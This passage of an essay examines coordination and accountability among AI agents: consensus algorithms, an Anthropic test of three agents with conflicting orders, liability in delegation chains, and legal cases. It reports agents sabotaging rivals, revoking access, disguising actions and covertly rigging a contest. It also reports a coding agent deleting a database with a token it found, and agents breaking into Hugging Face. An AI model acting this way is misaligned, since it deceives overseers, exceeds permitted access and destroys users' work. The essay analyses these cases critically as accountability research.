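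Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Contributors became less sharply divided into two camps, including those active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent, possibly because new contributors earn the right to write notes by rating them, and it is easier to spot a flaw in a note than to check that its sources support it. Independent evaluators gave higher scores to notes from after the switch, but the difference could be due to chance. Other things on the platform changed at the same time, so the comparison can't prove that bridging caused any of these differences.

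The clearest drawback is that only about 13 per cent of posts with at least one note ever display one. The note appears 26 hours after the post on average, but half of a typical post's sharing happens within about six hours. If the remaining sharing keeps halving every six hours, about 95 per cent of it is over before the note appears. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm left more than 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished.

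Bridging makes cheating harder. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) points out that a note needs support from users with opposing views, so fake votes from one side aren't enough. An attacker would need accounts with a convincing history on each side, although agents could build these histories over time with little effort.

A minority that belongs to neither side may still get no protection. Suppose the valley's main dispute is between farmers and conservationists, and both would accept flooding a caravan site where ten families live. A bridging algorithm would rate that proposal highly because it has support from both sides.

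### A machine that drafts agreements

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind researchers that writes proposals itself, whereas Community Notes can only choose among notes that people have written. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and returns the winning statement. Members then criticise the statement, and the machine revises it.

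The voting rule it uses can break a cycle like the valley's, so by Arrow's theorem the rule must violate one of the other conditions. It violates the last one, so adding or removing a draft can change how two others rank against each other.

More than 5,700 people took part in the study. They preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after using the AI mediator, but not after unmediated discussions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that the first statements reflected minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that the revised statements gave those views extra weight.

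These groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the machine, warn that statements for much larger groups might become bland. Everyone in the valley could endorse "we should protect what matters most to residents", but the agents couldn't use that to decide which gate to open. The machine is also built to maximise agreement, which may work against the kind of discussion valued by Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus.

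*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) let agents take part in debates for absent people. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions and ranks statements without asking the user again. The statements that agents identified as closest to their users' views tended to be vague, while the most specific ones represented users less well. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were also more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of those. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Users could correct their agent at any time, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Some of the agreement in such a system may therefore come from the models rather than the people.

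### Three agents with incompatible orders

In these schemes, people or their agents meet to look for a settlement. Agents may also face a conflict nobody told them about. In a test by Anthropic, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, but only one version could run in the end. Anthropic ran the four-hour test 120 times for each model.

The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they shut down one another's programs, revoked one another's access and disguised their own actions. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds.

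| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, whereas with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative, and can use force faster.

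In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked a person to step in. Contests settled several Mythos 5 runs. In one, the agent using Rust, a language known for speed, suggested measures that looked neutral but that it expected to win on, and reminded itself not to be seen picking them for that reason. It won, and the losers handed over the program.

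The losing agents had no clear right to do that. Their users had asked for a program in a particular language and had never agreed to a contest. Similarly, a lawyer in the United States can negotiate for a client, but professional rules leave the decision to settle to the client. By Resnick's standard, the agents didn't reach a consensus either, because they never answered the losing users' reasons for wanting another language. Those users may have cared more about whether their staff could maintain the program than about how fast it ran. Choosing speed as the test largely determined the winner, much as the order of votes did in the valley.

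An agent needs no permission to stop the sabotage, because no user had the right to order it. Törnberg would let agents decide how to pursue a goal but leave the goals to people, who should answer to those affected. On that view, the agents could agree to a ceasefire, keep all three versions safe and even test them, but should then report the results and wait for people to decide. If the three users worked for one company, their manager could choose. If they had equal claims to the program, they would have to agree on the test themselves.

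Waiting for people to answer slows the work, and agents that interrupt them over every small conflict would be of little use. An agent could reasonably give way on a file name without asking. It has the strongest reason to ask when it would be giving up the main thing its user wanted, or when nobody could reverse the decision later.

Sometimes an irreversible decision can't wait. If the river rises while Ruth, Omar and Lena are asleep, the agents have to open one of the gates. The council could agree on a rule in advance, such as protecting the farms, the church and the reserve in turn.

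## Who is responsible when no one was in charge?

If the agents in the valley follow the council's rule and flood the farms, the farmers know to ask the council for compensation, because it made the rule. When a task has passed through several agents with different operators, it is harder to know whom to ask.

Suppose Grace tells her shopping app's agent to get her insulin delivered by Friday, as cheaply as possible. The insulin costs £120 and spoils if it gets too warm. The pharmacy packs it with ice that lasts a day and tells Grace's agent so. Grace's agent hires a broker's agent to find the cheapest courier that can meet the deadline, but the broker's order form has no field for temperature. The broker's agent hires a courier's agent, which is instructed to send out only full vans, so it leaves the parcel in a warm depot for two days until a van is full. The parcel arrives on Thursday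 with the insulin spoiled, and Grace pays £80 extra to have a replacement rushed to her. She has lost £200, even though every agent in this delegation chain followed its instructions.

### Causing, blame, liability and putting things right

Asking who is responsible can mean at least four things. One is who caused the harm, meaning it would not have happened without them. Another is who is to blame, which usually requires that they did something wrong and could have known better. A third is who is liable, meaning the law makes them pay. The last is who has to answer for the harm by explaining what happened and putting it right.

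People are often responsible in one sense but not in another. An employer can be liable for a driver's crash without being to blame for it, and a new hospital director has to answer for infections that began under the previous one. In Grace's case, she and all three companies helped to cause the loss, since a different choice by any of them could have saved the insulin. Blame depends on what each of them knew, controlled and gained.

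| | What it or its agent knew | What it controlled | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Insulin must stay cold | The deadline and the order to buy cheaply | £3 saved on delivery |
| Shopping app | The ice would last a day | What its agent passed on | £1 fee |
| Broker | The parcel came from a pharmacy | The order form and the choice of courier | £2 commission |
| Courier | The parcel would wait two days in a warm depot | The depot and the vans | £6 for the delivery |

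Nobody knew both that the ice would last one day and that the parcel would wait for two. The app seems most to blame, because its agent had the warning and hired a broker that couldn't pass it on. Nobody at the app read the pharmacy's message, but the company chose to have an agent read such messages. The broker comes next, since anyone who takes orders from pharmacies should expect some parcels to need cooling. The courier had the most control and earned the most, but had little reason to expect harm.

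### Many hands, or none

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He wanted to judge people individually, by what they contributed and what they could have known and done. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing, and blaming everyone, because that treats a clerk who objected to a decision the same as the minister who insisted on it.

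No one is at the top of Grace's chain, but it is short enough for a person to examine. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, on agents that divide a task among thousands of others. By the time they finish, no person can easily reconstruct who decided what.

When many hands contribute to a harm, some people may be to blame even if they are hard to identify. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Suppose the courier's agent learned to wait for full vans because this saved fuel, though nobody told it to. Its developer could not have predicted this behavior, and the courier company did not choose it, so blaming either seems unfair.

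Such gaps are probably rarer than this argument suggests, because people can be to blame for a kind of harm without foreseeing how it would happen. A courier that lets an agent decide how long parcels wait can foresee that some will spoil, and can set a limit. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that decided by itself to fix a problem with its login details. It found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. Nobody told it to do that, but people had left a powerful token within its reach and had stored the backups close to the database.

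*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes two replies to Matthias. One is from Peter Königs, who doubts that responsibility gaps are a real problem because existing institutions can handle the uncertainty that remains. If lightning had struck the courier's van, for example, nobody would be to blame, and insurance could still pay Grace. I think this reply works for accidents like this, which don't become more common when nobody is blamed, but not for gaps that companies can create. A company may hand risky decisions to an agent in order to escape blame for them.

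Daniel Tigard asks instead who should correct what went wrong. The broker could add a temperature box to its form tomorrow, whether or not it was to blame for leaving one out. This can prevent another loss while the companies are still arguing about this one. But it doesn't return Grace's £200, and a company has little reason to volunteer for an expensive repair if others might do it.

### A theorem about dividing responsibility

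Tibebu and Shemtaga tried to prove that responsibility sometimes cannot be divided at all. They set four requirements for dividing it among people and agents:

- A party has a share only if it helped to cause the outcome.
- Its share is no larger than the probability it could have given to the outcome when it acted.
- At least one party has more than some minimum share.
- The shares add up to 1.

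The theorem applies only if people and agents influence one another in a loop, so it does not apply to Grace's chain, which runs one way. The chain would contain a loop if a dispatcher at the courier company added vans whenever bookings rose, the courier's agent cut prices whenever vans had space, and the broker's agent booked more deliveries whenever prices fell. The proof also assumes that such loops settle into a stable state, and that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would do and what it chooses for itself.

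Each agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often it does something its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The two scores are multiplied for each agent in a loop with people, and Λ is the smallest product. The number of members in the smallest such loop is n.

The main step is a limit on foresight. Part of the outcome depends on choices that an agent makes for reasons the others can't see, so Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member could have given the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second requirement, no member's share can be larger than that. The theorem concerns outcomes that only members of the loop cause, so nobody outside it can take a share. The members can therefore carry at most n(1 − Λ) between them. If this is less than 1, the shares cannot add up to 1, which happens when

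Λ > 1 − 1/n.

In the three-member loop above, the threshold is about 0.67. If the lower-scoring agent has scores of 0.9 and 0.8, Λ is 0.72. Each member can then carry at most 0.28 of the responsibility, so the three together carry at most 0.84, and at least 16 per cent falls to nobody. More audits would help only if they also made the agents less independent.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they note that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real agents.

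The second requirement is the weak point, because the probability of a harm is a poor measure of someone's share of the blame for it. If a driver runs a red light knowing there is a one in ten chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, the requirement limits the driver to at most a tenth of the responsibility, even if nobody else did anything wrong. The rest would belong to nobody, although the case involves no AI and no loop. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible.

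The limit on foresight is also doubtful, because people can predict an outcome without knowing the agents' reasons. If nine in ten parcels spoil in a heatwave, almost regardless of what the agents decide, everyone can predict with about 90 per cent confidence that any given parcel will spoil.

The threshold also has odd consequences. To cross it in a loop of three, every agent would have to act in ways its supervisor would not approve more than two thirds of the time. A company that kept running such an agent would seem to be to blame for that alone. The threshold rises to nine tenths in a loop of ten, so adding members makes it easier to assign all the responsibility, whereas in Thompson's problem adding members makes it harder.

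Even if we accept the theorem, it doesn't show that accountability fails. Under joint liability, Grace could collect the whole £200 from any one of the companies that were legally at fault, and that company could then try to recover part of it from the others. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Neither rule limits Grace's compensation to what each company could foresee. The companies still have to divide the bill, but they can do it roughly, and after Grace has been paid.

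Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise that groups can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its requirements, and they mention joint liability as a precedent for holding several parties responsible together. Their result is therefore better read as a reason not to divide blame by foresight.

### Keeping track of who owes what

Liability rules apply after something has gone wrong. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) sets out duties that agents take on before they start work. The basic unit is a commitment, which records one delegated task and what each side owes.

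In Grace's chain, the broker's agent would open a commitment by sending the courier's agent a proposal. The proposal would set out the intended result, when work should start, how to tell that it is finished, and what the courier's agent may do and spend. The broker's agent would then have to manage the request. The courier's agent would owe nothing yet, and could accept, decline or propose other terms.

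Once the courier's agent accepts the task, it has to do the work and report anything that affects the result. The broker's agent has to watch for trouble and step in if necessary. It still owes Grace's agent a delivery, because handing on a task does not cancel its earlier promise. If the courier's agent hires a driver's agent, it has to oversee that agent in the same way and still owes the broker's agent the delivery.

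Agents handle changes one link at a time. If the parcel has to wait two days, the courier's agent tells the broker's agent, which can find another courier or ask Grace's agent to change the terms. New terms take effect only when both sides agree. When the parcel arrives, the courier's agent submits evidence, and the broker's agent checks it against the agreed terms before closing the commitment.

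With this system, the insulin would probably have survived if the terms had said "keep below 8°C" and required a temperature record. If Grace's agent had left out those requirements, every agent could have fulfilled its commitments while the insulin spoiled. The system makes agents responsible for meeting the terms, but someone else has to make sure the terms are right.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the mechanism on office-style tasks in which tools sometimes failed. They split the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish alone. With GPT-5.4, teams using the mechanism scored 72.8 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for the best of ten other methods. With a much smaller model, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3.

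The agents reported every failure and changed what they were doing after 99 per cent of them. Those changes solved or avoided the problem 67 per cent of the time. Under one rival method, agents reported and reacted to about 95 per cent of failures, but only a third of their reactions worked, which suggests that fixing problems was harder than noticing them.

The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the mechanism. The responsibility score averages four measures: how many failures agents reported, how many they reacted to, how many reactions worked, and how much of the task they completed.

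| Version | Task score | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| No stated duties for the agent handing over a task | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| No stated duties for the agent accepting it | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| No tracking of each commitment's stage | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| No links between commitments | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| No standard messages | 46.7 | 69.3 |

Both sides' duties seem to matter, since results fell when either set was missing. This is good evidence that clear duties help agents finish work, but weaker evidence about blame. In a separate test, the researchers used the mechanism to identify which agent had caused a failure and what mistake it had made. The mechanism scored 66 out of 100 for naming the agent, but only 15 for getting both the agent and the mistake right. The other systems they compared did worse, so courts should be cautious about letting one AI system decide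 which other one was at fault.

An agent also has no money of its own to repay Grace, and Nguyen and colleagues say their mechanism does not replace human accountability.

### Four simpler devices

Törnberg recommends a named operator for every agent, which would at least tell Grace which companies to contact. Weinstock and his colleagues at Harvard compare agents with clear owners to dogs, whose owners answer for what they do. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, which does limited damage, while a system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Freely copied models with no clear owner are like foxes if they do little harm, and like wolves, which people in medieval England hunted down, if they are dangerous. Naming operators works for agents with clear owners but does little about dangerous models that have none.

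If each company signed the messages it passed on, Grace could see where the warning was lost. The warning about ice would be in the pharmacy's message but not in the app's order to the broker. But the signatures could also help each company prove that it did exactly what the company before it asked.

One possible way to deal with that problem is to make whoever hands on a task the default owner of any part the next party has not accepted. The broker agreed to find a courier, and the courier agreed to a Friday deadline. Neither agreed to keep the parcel cold, so that job would stay with the app, which would have to pay Grace. The app would then have a reason to avoid brokers that can't pass on a temperature requirement.

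Giving one party the whole loss can also prevent more harm than dividing it exactly. Say one insulin parcel in 50 spoils, at a loss of £200, so the average loss is £4 per parcel. A box that keeps the insulin cold for a week costs £1.50. A courier that must cover the whole loss will buy the box. If Grace and the three companies each bear a quarter, the average loss is £1 each, and none of them would spend £1.50 to avoid it. They could share the cost of the box, but they would have to agree to do so first.

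But the rule has to assign responsibility to a party that can act. If only one parcel in 20 contains medicine and the courier can't tell which, it would have to box all 20, spending £30 to save £4. The courier needs the app's information as well as a reason to use it.

Compulsory insurance would pay Grace even if the company at fault had closed or run out of money. But it can make companies careless, unless those with more claims pay higher premiums. Insurers also rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. If many couriers use the same agent and it leaves 10,000 insulin parcels in warm depots during one heatwave, the claims come to £2 million at once.

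Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a Washington discussion of a proposal modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each plant operator buys insurance, and the whole industry shares the cost of an accident beyond what that insurance covers. The law also caps what the industry pays, so victims or taxpayers bear part of the risk of the largest disasters.

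I would combine these devices. For small consumer losses, I would start with a named operator and a default owner, because they are cheap and the victim doesn't have to investigate the chain. Insurance is worth its cost when agents could do more damage than their operators can pay for.

### Records that watch people

All these devices except the default owner depend on records, and even the default-owner rule needs proof of what each party accepted. But if these records give every company in the chain Grace's full order, they all learn that she probably has diabetes. The courier could use the log to time its dispatcher's breaks, and an insurer could use it to set Grace's premiums. If the people in the log can neither see who reads it nor object, keeping it is surveillance, even if the company started it to settle claims.

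Most of this information is unnecessary. The courier needs to know that a parcel must stay below 8°C, but not what is in it or why Grace needs it. In Nguyen and colleagues' mechanism, agents send each update only to the parties it concerns, so no company has to see the whole chain.

Companies can keep their own records and give an independent body only a fingerprint of each one, which is a short code computed from the record. If anyone edits the record, it will no longer produce the same code. After a complaint, the companies hand over the records and the independent body checks them against the codes. It can detect tampering without having read anyone's orders beforehand. The companies should delete the records once the time limit for claims has passed, and Grace should be able to see who has opened hers.

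### The law in late 2026

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46). They can still present evidence about causation, what they could foresee and the fault of others.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for cars. A car using the software reaches a closed road, speeds up and injures a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian still has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness led to the injury, but the company can't defend itself by saying that the software made its own decision. No court had ruled on that defence when legislators banned it. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the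 bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability. That objection seems wrong, because the final text expressly keeps those arguments.

AB 316 would help someone like Grace only a little. The courier could not blame its agent for leaving the parcel in the depot, but it could say that nobody had told it the parcel contained insulin, and point to the broker's form. The law rules out blaming the AI, but the problem of many hands remains among the other parties.

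In an early test case, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California's computer crime law over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on the new section to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. LASST also accuses OpenAI of deliberately turning off safety filters and failing to supervise the test properly, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026). OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

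The case may depend instead on what harm LASST suffered and what OpenAI knew. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST itself was not hacked. It is suing under an unfair competition law for a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without permission. AB 316's new section covers harm to the person who sues, and LASST claims it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explain the incident to others. The computer crime law also requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". AB 316 removes a defense, but it doesn't establish what anyone at OpenAI knew.

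The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause injury, damage property or destroy data. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them.

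In the EU, Grace could argue that the app's agent was defective because it dropped a safety warning. She would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But the Directive covers defective products rather than bad services, so if the software worked properly and the courier's depot was too hot, she would have to rely on ordinary contract or negligence law.

Courts have also begun to reject companies' attempts to deny responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the wrong rules for bereavement fares. The airline had suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check them. Both cases concern what a system told people, which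 is simpler to judge than a chain of agents acting for different companies.

In a 2020 case in Singapore, trading software had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the court had to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake. It looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test makes sense for software that follows fixed rules, but if an agent works out its own methods, a court would often find that the programmer had no guilty knowledge.

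Negligence law has a similar limit, because a victim who has to prove carelessness gets nothing if the company took reasonable care and its agent still caused harm. Hawthorne (2026) notes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of AI companies now say even the best safeguards may not stop agents from doing things their users never authorised. The lack of compensation in such cases is the strongest argument for strict liability, because the company profits from running the agent and can insure against the harm more easily than the victim can.

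In October 2026, two US senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could make developers and operators liable, even criminally, when their agents hack something. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A courier that accepted such terms might be unable to recover its losses from the provider. Grace never agreed to them, so they should not stop her from suing the provider directly.

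### Who deserves the credit?

The question of who is responsible applies to praise as well as blame. OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result, but the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach behind it. They built a fluid flow from infinitely many well-behaved layers that together produced unlimited speed. Their version needed an external force that was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using several companies' AI models, then made the force smooth for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

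OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour about this work, which it believed had solved a Millennium Prize problem. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to the result on the Euler equations with an external force, but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's model had solved another version of the Euler problem in a completely different way. But its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

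The four meanings of responsibility apply here too. All these people and agents helped cause the result, as did OpenAI's staff, who chose the problem and passed ideas between groups of agents. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. One can agree and still admire what the agents did, because praising one contributor, like blaming one, doesn't leave less for the others. The million-dollar prize would have to be divided, but OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim it. The people who published the proof must answer for it by explaining it and correcting any errors in the written version.

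Companies try to pass blame to others, but people compete for credit, so a good record of who contributed what would be more useful here than a default owner. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. The prompts could reveal whether its staff had steered the agents toward the pair's approach, but not whether the model had already learned from the pair's work.

Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, during the project and asked whether that material had played a part. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. Removing identifying details protects users' privacy, but may also make it harder for them to prove that a company's model learned from their work.
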